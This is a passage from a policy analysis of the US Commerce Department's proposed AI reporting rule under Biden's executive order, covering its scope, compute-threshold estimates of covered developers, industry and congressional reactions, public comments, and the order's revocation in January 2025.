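BIS's questions had to address four topics. Three came from Biden's order: training work and its security, the control and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth was "other information" about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS attributed this topic to the order too, but it does not appear in the text in the Federal Register (2023). The order referred to red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, whereas the rule covered any "relevant" red-team testing and did not mention NIST. Companies would therefore have had to report a wider range of tests,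 but officials would have found it harder to compare companies' results.

Under the proposed rule, the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Bullock thought this phrase would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". The fourth topic was already broad, but it mainly concerned the safety of models and threats to national security. The phrase would have let BIS also ask about a company's finances, suppliers or staff, as it does in most of its surveys. BIS could also have changed its questions from quarter to quarter as the technology developed, without proposing a new rule and inviting comments.

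BIS also needed the phrase to carry out the order. Biden had required cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, and neither is among the four topics. If BIS could not ask about other topics, it would have had to argue that a cluster's location was a matter of national security under the fourth topic.

The January survey already seems to have gone beyond the order's list. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the software trade group SIIA discussed which benchmarks BIS collected to measure models' general performance. SIIA also wanted BIS to put less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development and to describe the role of outside evaluators more accurately. These are reasonable subjects for a survey of AI developers, but they might have surprised a company that had prepared only for those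 in Biden's order.

Companies could not be sure what BIS would ask, which made the 30-day deadline harder to meet. Even the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, suggested that BIS describe the required information more clearly.

### Why BIS wanted the reports

BIS gave three main reasons for the rule, all connected with the defence industry. It wanted to make sure the industry could get dual-use foundation models, to judge whether the models were reliable and secure, and to prepare for enemies who might use them.

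On supply, BIS argued that other countries were building such models into their military equipment and that American manufacturers would have to do the same to stay competitive. The government might also support the development of "specific types of models", depending on what the reports showed. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, told contractors that the government might use the results to find capabilities it wanted to buy and gaps it could help fill.

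Officials wanted information about each company's general cybersecurity resources and practices, as well as how it protected particular models. BIS was concerned about hostile use by non-state groups as well as foreign governments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emphasised these reasons differently in its press release of 9 September. It described the information as vital for making AI safe, secure against cyberattacks and hard to misuse, but did not mention a possible shortage of models. It also cited "stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained none. BIS defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information on safety and security. Officials would hardly have needed a new count every three months to check whether the defence industry had enough suppliers. Safety was probably the main reason for the schedule, even though supply was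 closer to the traditional purpose of the Defense Production Act.

Some lawyers expected BIS to use the reports for export controls, which it also administers. Winston & Strawn thought the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from benefiting China. In *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), Mayer Brown expected them to help officials identify where new AI licensing controls were needed. BIS did not mention export controls among its reasons, but its staff would have found it hard to ignore what they learned from the reports when writing the next set of controls.

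### How the rule differed from the order

Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies on an "ongoing basis" but did not itself require companies to file anything. The proposed rule would have imposed that requirement and set four filing dates a year.

The consequences for a company that never sent the first email are less clear. The penalties in Part 702 apply to people who fail to answer a survey or other request, and this company would not have received one. Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have "significant bite", partly because it contained no penalties of its own. Arnold & Porter assumed that the government could demand the information or prosecute the company. That assumption may have been right, because BIS would have issued the rule under section 705, which has its own criminal penalty. BIS could also have sent the company a survey,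 which the company would have had to answer, but only if officials had learned of the training run some other way.

BIS kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but left biological models to a separate survey. Developers of biological models would have had to report only if BIS identified them and sent them a questionnaire. BIS would probably have had more trouble finding small laboratories than the large companies that the quarterly rule covered.

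## How many developers were covered

The Commerce Department did not publish a list or a count of the developers that Biden's order covered. Anyone trying to work one out can easily mix up four different numbers:

| What is counted | Number while the order was in force |
|---|---|
| Companies that received the January 2024 survey | More than one, but BIS gave no figure |
| Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 operations | Almost certainly xAI, and probably several others |
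| Companies that had released a model above 10^26 operations | None publicly known |
| Owners of clusters above the cluster threshold | Possibly none counting at 16 bits, at least one counting at 8 bits |

These groups overlap only partly. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-4.5 on a Microsoft cluster, so a single training run could have required OpenAI to report the model and Microsoft to report the cluster. BIS chose which companies to survey, so a company below both thresholds could have received the questionnaire.

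### BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies

BIS gave its only estimate in the proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". This range covers models and clusters together. It counts companies that were already over a threshold, but the rule would have required reports from companies that planned to cross one within six months, so more companies could have had something to report than BIS estimated.

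The purpose of the estimate helps explain why it was so loose. Federal agencies ordinarily have to study how a new rule will affect small businesses, but they can skip the study if they certify that the rule will not significantly affect many of them. BIS included the estimate in its reasons for such a certification. Under the size standards it quoted, a small business has revenue of no more than $47 million a year, less than half the cost of a training run at the threshold. BIS needed to show only that the companies were large, whether there were two of them or 12.

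BIS also estimated that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With fifteen companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. With three, it would have been close to a full-time job at each company. BIS evidently expected at least one company to report, even though its range for the number of respondents started at zero.

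BIS stated that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, a post by Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch AI. The post was dated 5 April 2024, five months before BIS published the rule. BIS expected the number of covered companies to rise over the next few years, but noted that the Secretary of Commerce could slow the increase by updating the technical conditions.

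### General-purpose models

While the order was in force, no developer released a general-purpose model publicly known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first such model in its data. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25 operations, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. These are some of the largest, with the kind of evidence behind each estimate:

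| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and data |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

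The first three came out before the revocation and the last three after it. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimate, half the threshold, is the highest for any model released while the order was in force. That is not a large margin for such an estimate, so BIS was sensible to write "or virtually all". Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models. Three of those, OpenAI's o1 and the video generators Sora and Veo 2, also came out while the order was in force, and one of them could have passed 10^26 operations without anyone outside its developer knowing.

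Grok 3 almost certainly passed the threshold before the revocation. If xAI had trained it on 200,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation from 20 January until the end of February, that would have added about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, which still leaves 1.9 × 10^26 of Epoch's total for the period before 20 January. xAI must have finished earlier than that, because it released the model in February. So at least one company was over the model threshold in the order's last weeks, with a model it had not yet released.

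It is unclear whether BIS knew about xAI. The company was not among the fifteen that had made voluntary commitments in 2023, so officials could not have found it by working through that list. If BIS did not survey xAI in January 2024, xAI had no duty to report.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later in February 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for it conflict. Its figure of 6.4 × 10^25 operations, inferred from test scores, is well below the threshold. But in a separate analysis of training costs, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days, and wrote that it had better evidence for these numbers than for the number of operations. At 40 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit rating, the low figures come to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ones to 5.7 × 10^26. Even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, the total would be under 10^26 only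 if the chips averaged less than a third of their rated speed. GPT-4.5 therefore probably crossed the threshold too, and much of its training probably took place while the order was in force.

It is harder to judge how many other companies were planning such runs. Seven American developers had models on Epoch's list by January 2025: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A company that has trained a model with 10^25 operations might well try ten times as many, but some of the seven may have had no plans to do so. Amazon and Microsoft, which had no models on the list, may have had such plans. A figure between three and nine seems reasonable and is well within BIS's range.

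### Clusters

The best-known candidate for meeting the cluster threshold is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought online in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Colossus was just short of the threshold if measured at 16-bit precision and well over it at 8-bit. The estimate BIS published that month, a range of zero to 15, would have been literally correct at either precision. But whether the lower end should have been zero or one depended on which precision applied, and neither Biden nor BIS had specified that.

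xAI later doubled the number of chips, which put Colossus over the threshold on both ratings.

Microsoft's cluster at Goodyear, Arizona, is a similar case, but its numbers are less certain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 there. Even at the top of Epoch's range for the number of chips, the cluster would have fallen just short of the threshold at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, it would have been over the threshold if it had more than about 50,000 chips, which is near the bottom of the range. Only Microsoft would have had to report it, unless OpenAI also "possessed" the machines it was using.

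The threshold has since become much easier to reach. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, built with the cloud companies Oracle and Crusoe, was planned to have about 400,000 chips of a newer generation by 2026, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Together, the chips could perform at most about 10^21 operations per second, ten times the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in less than three days.

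A count of cluster owners would also include different companies from a count of leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used perhaps 20 to 30 per cent. Much of Google's hardware serves cloud customers, and both Google and Meta use a lot of theirs for tasks such as recommending videos and posts. On a cautious assumption about how quickly companies install the chips they buy, the world total was equivalent to about 12 million H100s, enough for almost 120 clusters at the 16-bit threshold if owners had arranged all of it that way. Because they had not, and because some of it was outside the United States, the number of reportable clusters must have been far smaller, though by then it was clearly above zero.

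### Biological models

The order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, needs a separate count. BIS's estimate is little help because it must have referred to the 10^26 threshold. The bureau wrote that the order's "minimum computational threshold" exceeded virtually all models in use. The minimum was the biological figure, however, and at least 324 models of all kinds were probably above it by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. BIS had also left biological models to a separate survey, and it described the covered companies as well-resourced technology firms, which suggests that it was not thinking about biology laboratories.

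At least one American company, EvolutionaryScale, crossed the biological threshold in 2024. Its protein-design model, ESM3, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. Commerce officials did not disclose whether they had surveyed the company or what it had told them.

No biological model is known to have come near the general threshold. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed.

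### The count after the revocation

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure was 10 under pessimistic assumptions about investment and 80 under optimistic ones. The central projection passed 200 by 2030. Epoch assumed that the computing used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models would grow by 18 per cent a year.

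These are counts of models. The number of companies would be lower, because a leading developer may train several large models in a year. Epoch counted only models with their own large training run. For example, it treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every version would get a higher number. Epoch's data also leave out unannounced models.

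The public record has not kept up with the projection. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 3. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year over the long run. At that rate, the largest known run should have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 operations by then. Either developers had stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs, or those runs were growing more slowly.

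There is evidence for the second explanation at OpenAI. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could get better results in the time available by putting more effort into post-training. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the experiments behind GPT-5 probably took more compute than those behind GPT-4.5. The order's threshold would not have captured that increase, because it applied to the operations used to train a model, not to earlier experiments.

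### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credited rapid improvements in algorithms.

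backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. That makes the figure roughly comparable with the order's threshold and with BIS's definition of training.

Outsiders had guessed too high partly because of how they estimate training compute when a developer publishes nothing. Epoch AI plots the known training compute of some models against their scores on standard tests, then uses that relationship to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose true figures it already had, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the real number. The method overestimates compute when an efficient developer gets a high score from relatively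 little of it. Epoch knew about this problem and declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores because better algorithms would probably have made the result too high.

Estimates from hardware can also go wrong. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic had used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Claude Opus 4 series, assuming it used 8-bit numbers. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers, a smaller model and about half as many chips. Number format alone can change such an estimate by a factor of two, and outsiders usually cannot observe which format a developer used.

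A company's spending on computing is an even poorer guide, because it also pays for running experiments and answering customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At Clark's price of $104 million for 10^26 operations, that quarter's spending would pay for almost a hundred runs at the threshold, but Anthropic plainly was not doing that many.

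Outside counts of models above 10^26 operations are therefore probably too high, at least where they rest on test scores. Epoch's projection of 30 such models by the start of 2027 now looks too high, and its lower figure of 10 looks more plausible. Claude Opus 4, one of only two models on the mid-2025 list with an estimate above 10^26, may have used fewer operations than that. Epoch had marked the estimate as speculative and thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Kaplan's remarks were about models released in 2026, so they do not settle the question for Opus 4, which was released in 2025. They also cover only one company, and the hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 suggests that estimates from test scores can be too low when a developer gets lower scores from the same amount of computing.

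Kaplan's statement implies that if the order had still been in force in 2026, its original model threshold would not have required Anthropic to report most of that year's Claude models. Officials could have learned nothing through that threshold about some of the most capable systems in the world.

Anthropic would probably still have had to report. Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. Under BIS's proposed rule, one such training run would have brought a company into the scheme, and BIS could then have asked about all the dual-use foundation models the company was developing, including those below the threshold. By 2026, the threshold was better at identifying which developers to question than which models were dangerous. It would have missed a developer that matched the leaders' results using only smaller models.

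Staying below the threshold is becoming easier. Nesov guesses that methods Anthropic adopted during 2026 produce the same results with about a third of the compute. If so, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train early in the year could be reproduced with about 10^26 by year's end, and any further improvement would take it below the threshold.

Post-training adds to the difficulty. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, with reinforcement learning accounting for much of the gain. Epoch also estimates that they used nearly the same training compute, at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4.5, which may have crossed the threshold, scored 137 on the same index, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 despite weaker pre-training.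 The companies tested their models under different conditions, so small differences mean little, but test settings alone are unlikely to explain o3's 12-point lead.

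## How companies, advocates and politicians responded

Far more organisations took a position on Biden's reporting requirements than would ever have had to file a report. Technology leaders generally welcomed the order, according to BigDATAwire's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable Reactions* (2023), although some wanted Biden to go further and others wanted new laws from Congress.

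Trade associations were less happy with the order. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* reported that NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce and the software group SIIA found it too broad and confusing. Axios (2023) reported that Carl Szabo of NetChoice called it an "AI red tape wish list" that would stifle new companies. Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to NetChoice and also to industry groups that had welcomed the order, so a trade association's statement is weak evidence of what any one member thought. The complaint about breadth was also aimed at the order as a whole, and it fits section 4.2(a) poorly because that section applied to so few companies.

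The largest developers said little in public about the reporting requirements. Google and Anthropic gave no comment when a reporter asked for one in November 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Microsoft pointed to testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, had supported the licensing of AI by an independent government body, which would be much stricter than reporting. OpenAI pointed to a tweet by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who favoured regulating established companies with powerful models but warned governments not to damage competition. Days after Biden signed the order, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also backed a statement at a British summit that supported a role for governments in testing models. Companies that held these positions could presumably accept reporting requirements, but they did not endorse section 4.2(a) in any of these statements.

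### Start-ups and open models

Investors and founders were among the sharpest early critics. In early November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Biden with its concerns. The signers included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer of open models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said requiring AI companies to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to Stars and Stripes.

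Most start-ups would have had nothing to report. The requirements applied only to companies that were planning a training run costing something like $100 million in computing, or that had a cluster with tens of thousands of chips. But the Commerce Secretary could lower the thresholds without going to Congress, so a founder who expected that to happen had a reason to object early.

Others suspected the large companies' motives. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought lobbyists for the big companies might turn regulation to the companies' advantage. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders had shaped the rules in their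 own favour.

The charge that the rule protected incumbents describes section 4.2(a) poorly. Rules protect incumbents when they impose costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. This rule imposed costs on the incumbents and almost no one else. The charge makes more sense as a prediction. If reporting had led to the kind of licensing that Smith supported, small developers might have needed permission from a regulator that had learned about AI from their largest competitors.

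Casado and Ng both worried that the order could affect the open-source community. Section 4.2(a) did not prohibit developers from publishing their models' weights, but it required those above the threshold to report who possessed the weights, which a developer cannot control after publishing them. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani identified six kinds of policy that might affect openness and found provisions of five kinds in the order. They still judged it "good news on paper", with much depending on the details.

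In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications, responded to the worry about open models with a report on models with publicly available weights. It found too little evidence about their additional risks to justify restrictions, but wanted the government to keep gathering evidence and preserve the option of restricting some future models. The headline of the Associated Press report, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024), included the accurate qualifier "for now at least". The dispute has continued since the revocation. In July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz joined Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about twenty others in signing a letter defending open models, according to Fortune (2026).

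Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to the threshold. Tech Newsday's *President Biden takes action on AI regulation* (2023) reported that he compared it to counting lines of code in software. Richard Socher of the search company You.com wanted regulators to look at harmful applications instead. Delangue's comparison is partly fair, since a program's length doesn't determine how much harm it can do. But Biden used the number only to decide who had to report, and the reports were to cover what the models could do. The comparison looks stronger after Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

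### Opposition in Congress and the states

In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the reporting scheme "lacks legal authority". Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, quoted them on 21 March at a House subcommittee hearing that she chaired. Her prepared remarks, published as the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), cite their argument that the Defense Production Act allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". The broad wording of section 705 of the Act is a fairly good reply to that argument. "Gatekeep" was also inaccurate, because the scheme did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

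The transcript, House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), shows how far some descriptions of the scheme had drifted from its text:

- Mace's prepared remarks had companies notifying the government if they were considering "powerful new AI systems". When she spoke, she left out "powerful", and with it any hint of a threshold.
- She also described companies as sharing their "crown jewel secrets" with the Commerce Department "on a daily basis". The order's phrase was "on an ongoing basis", and it asked how companies protected their model weights, not for the weights themselves.
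- Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". Section 4.2(a) asked for the results of companies' own tests.

Mace had a stronger point when she asked whether the department could keep the information safe. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought the reports could become a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, answered that the department could not be trusted with such data. Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings and the only witness the Democrats had invited, answered that it could. The location of a cluster is hard to hide, but a file describing how each leading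 developer guards its weights would be valuable to spies and hackers, and confidentiality rules would not stop them from stealing it.

The witnesses also discussed free speech. Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over test results "even those concerning politics or religion". Thierer feared that officials would use such results to pressure companies informally, and Chilson thought people might become reluctant to use AI tools to say things the government disliked. None of the four subjects on Biden's interim list of tests concerned politics or religion. The objection would have applied better to the rule BIS proposed six months later, which would have let officials ask about subjects beyond those listed.

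Mace also worried about the precedent. She asked whether, if AI justified such demands, a President could use the same law to get sensitive plans from companies in any new field. Thierer and Huddleston agreed that a President could, and Chilson complained that the order contained "no limiting principle". Turner Lee replied that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated, and that Congress could still set the limits. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the reporting rule, also urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

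Republicans did not all agree about the order. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted praise for it from witnesses Republicans had chosen for the previous hearing, including one who called it an important step toward American leadership in AI. But the party's position soon hardened. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to revoke the whole order, which they described as dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. They did not single out the reporting requirements.

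### Comments on the proposed reporting rule

BIS received only about 50 comments by the 11 October 2024 deadline, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The commenters included developers, trade associations, think tanks, and advocates of open software, such as Mozilla (2024). Hinckley Allen took the low number as a sign that BIS would issue a final rule within months.

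Most of the industry's comments were about how often companies would have to report. The trade groups and Anthropic all thought four times a year was too much:

| | Reports | Time to answer BIS's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Quarterly | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Twice a year | Longer, according to Bullock |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | 60 days |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | No request |
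| US Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | No request |

Fewer reports would have left gaps. Each notification under the proposed rule covered plans for the next six months, so two a year would have covered the whole year with no overlap, and one would have covered only half of it unless BIS also asked companies to look further ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) that the frequency be based on how long large training runs usually last. Epoch AI estimated that the training run for GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. A company could decide on a run of that length just after filing a half-yearly report and finish it before the next one was due. With quarterly reports, the run would almost always have been under way on at least one filing date.

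The trade groups supported their case for fewer reports by disputing BIS's estimate of the work involved. CCIA divided the total of 5,000 hours a year by 15, the top of BIS's range for the number of companies, and objected that the result, 333 hours per company, "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same calculation and reported that its members also found the figure too low. It said each report would require the staff who run the computing infrastructure and build and test the models, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and lawyers to support them all.

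The 333 hours a year that the Chamber called BIS's maximum for each company is closer to a minimum, because the same total divided among fewer companies would have given each of them more. The trade groups were still probably right that 333 hours was too low. It comes to about 83 hours for each quarterly report, or two weeks of one person's time, for work that involved half a dozen teams.

None of them offered its own estimate of the burden. If the true burden had been ten times higher and each hour had cost $300, a company would have spent about $1 million a year, or one per cent of the computing cost of a single training run at the threshold. Money was therefore a weak reason to object. The better argument is that the reports would have taken up the time of the few people at each developer who test models for dangerous capabilities.

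SIIA (2024) also feared that quarterly reports would burden start-ups eager to use AI, but using a model or building a product on one would not have triggered a report. Its concern that BIS might collect more information than it could use was stronger. CCIA agreed that quarterly filings would strain BIS. The bureau had asked Congress that July for money to hire more technical experts.

### Security and the choice of questions

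All three trade groups wanted stronger protection for the reports. Companies were to notify BIS by email, and CCIA asked for a safer method. SIIA pointed out that if a company encrypts an attachment and then emails the password separately, anyone who gets into the inbox has both. It suggested a portal like the one software suppliers use to certify their security practices to the government, and wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system. These requests were sensible and inexpensive, and they addressed the problem Mace had raised in March.

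The groups also wanted BIS to make clear that the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the reports. The confidentiality rule in section 705 probably already protected the reports, so BIS could have confirmed this without giving anything up.

Several requests concerned the questions BIS would ask. CCIA wanted BIS to write a standard questionnaire after an open consultation and to consult again before changing it. SIIA wanted BIS to ask only for what it needed for national defence, but to let companies explain their answers. For example, a developer may prevent misuse partly through the product built on the model, which a form about the model alone would miss. SIIA expected the questions to change over time, because the standard benchmarks were imperfect and companies could game them. It also hoped BIS would align its requirements with those the European Union was still drafting, so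 that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

Both groups recommended that BIS adopt the method for counting training compute that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had worked out since the January survey. A shared method would have made the reports comparable. It would also have let the companies nearest the threshold decide how to count their own compute, so BIS would have needed to check the method carefully.

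OpenAI went further than Anthropic, according to Bullock. It asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Most of that wording comes from section 4.2(a), so OpenAI was in effect asking BIS to keep to the order's stated purpose. Standard questions would have helped officials compare companies' safety tests. Several law firms expected BIS to draw on the reports when it wrote export controls, and the limit on use might have prevented that. The limit would also have answered critics who suspected Biden wanted the information mainly to design future regulation.

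The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, repeated two of the complaints from 2023. It argued that compute thresholds could miss capable models that use less compute, and that questions about ownership and possession are poorly suited to open-source projects. The second point is true of any model whose weights anyone can download, though a developer could have answered that it had published the weights. Few open-source projects would have had to answer, since even Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold.

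### Requests for more reporting

Organisations concerned with AI safety mostly supported the rule and wanted BIS to ask for more. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a registry of large clusters and the individual chips in them. Chip-makers would report large sales, cloud providers would verify the identity of domestic customers who used a lot of computing power, and developers would report which hardware they had used for each training run. Officials could then have checked a developer's count of operations against the hardware it had used. But a cluster at the threshold could contain 100,000 chips, and business groups had already opposed identity checks that applied only to foreign customers.

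Chaudhry also wanted companies to submit raw data from their red-team tests, with anonymous profiles of the testers. Average results can hide the one attempt in a thousand that produced a workable plan for a weapon, and a test that finds no danger is weak evidence if the testers knew no biology. This conflicted with the trade groups' request to collect as little as possible. Raw data from tests on biological weapons would be among the most dangerous files a government could lose, so there is a good argument for letting officials inspect them at the company instead.

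Chaudhry and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, both proposed a confidential channel for employees, who might know that their company's report was misleading. Palisade also wanted a ban on retaliation, but thought an anonymous channel would be useful even without the ban. BIS could easily have opened such a channel, but a ban on retaliation would probably have needed a new law, because section 705 deals with information, not how companies treat their staff.

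Palisade also proposed that BIS interview employees from different teams every quarter, which section 705 seems to allow, since it lets the government take testimony. It wanted companies to fill in a short summary for readers without technical training, and to report within five days any sudden advance that posed an imminent security risk. MIRI also wanted companies to report significant surprises without waiting for the next quarter. Palisade's most unusual proposal was that developers forecast when they or their competitors would build models with particular dangerous capabilities. These forecasts might have given the government more warning than any test result, but because they are opinions, a company could have objected to providing them under the First Amendment more easily than to answering questions of fact.

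### Who opposed reporting in principle

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell argued that it would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk, and that the government should seek voluntary cooperation from companies instead. No leading developer took that position. Bullock reviewed the comments in October 2024 and found that few developers had commented and none of them had objected to mandatory reporting as such.

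By then, even the trade associations were asking for amendments. SIIA, which had criticised the order in 2023, wrote that it supported the order's balance between safety and innovation. The Chamber offered to work with the department on the details. Those who objected in principle were mainly advocacy groups, politicians, and the investors and founders who had written to Biden.

Bullock's explanation is that the leading companies had already promised to share similar information with governments. A binding rule would have added some work, but also covered competitors that had not joined the White House's voluntary commitments, such as xAI. The companies had said in 2023 that good regulation could encourage investment and make people more comfortable with AI, while their critics thought they wanted to lock in their lead. Bullock's explanation is probably enough because the burden was so small,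 though OpenAI's request for limits on how the reports could be used suggests that it was wary of what they might lead to.

The division was only approximate. Few developers commented under their own names, and the others' silence does not mean they agreed. Employees could also disagree with their company. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the Andreessen Horowitz letter less than four months after Meta joined the White House's voluntary commitments.

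## The revocation of January 2025 and its legal effect

Republicans had promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports from AI developers but not its power to collect them, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies, was unchanged. Three days later, Trump signed a second order dealing with the rules and policies agencies had produced under Biden's.

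### The two orders

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The AI order is 59th on the list, identified only by its number, date and title.

Trump also told the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the 78 documents and "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". He would not have needed this review if revoking an order automatically cancelled every action taken under it.

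The second order, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, was only about AI. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required Trump's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review the actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that were, or might be, obstacles to American dominance in AI. The agency responsible for each would then suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". An agency that could not finish this immediately had to grant every exemption its existing rules allowed.

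The second order opens with the statement that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later clause revokes anything, and the text refers to Biden's order as already revoked. The revocation therefore dates from 20 January.

Trump did not mention the reporting scheme, BIS or training compute in either order, and he set no deadline for the advisers' review. He singled out only two documents for revision, the White House budget office's memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and gave the budget director 60 days to revise them.

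### The stated reasons

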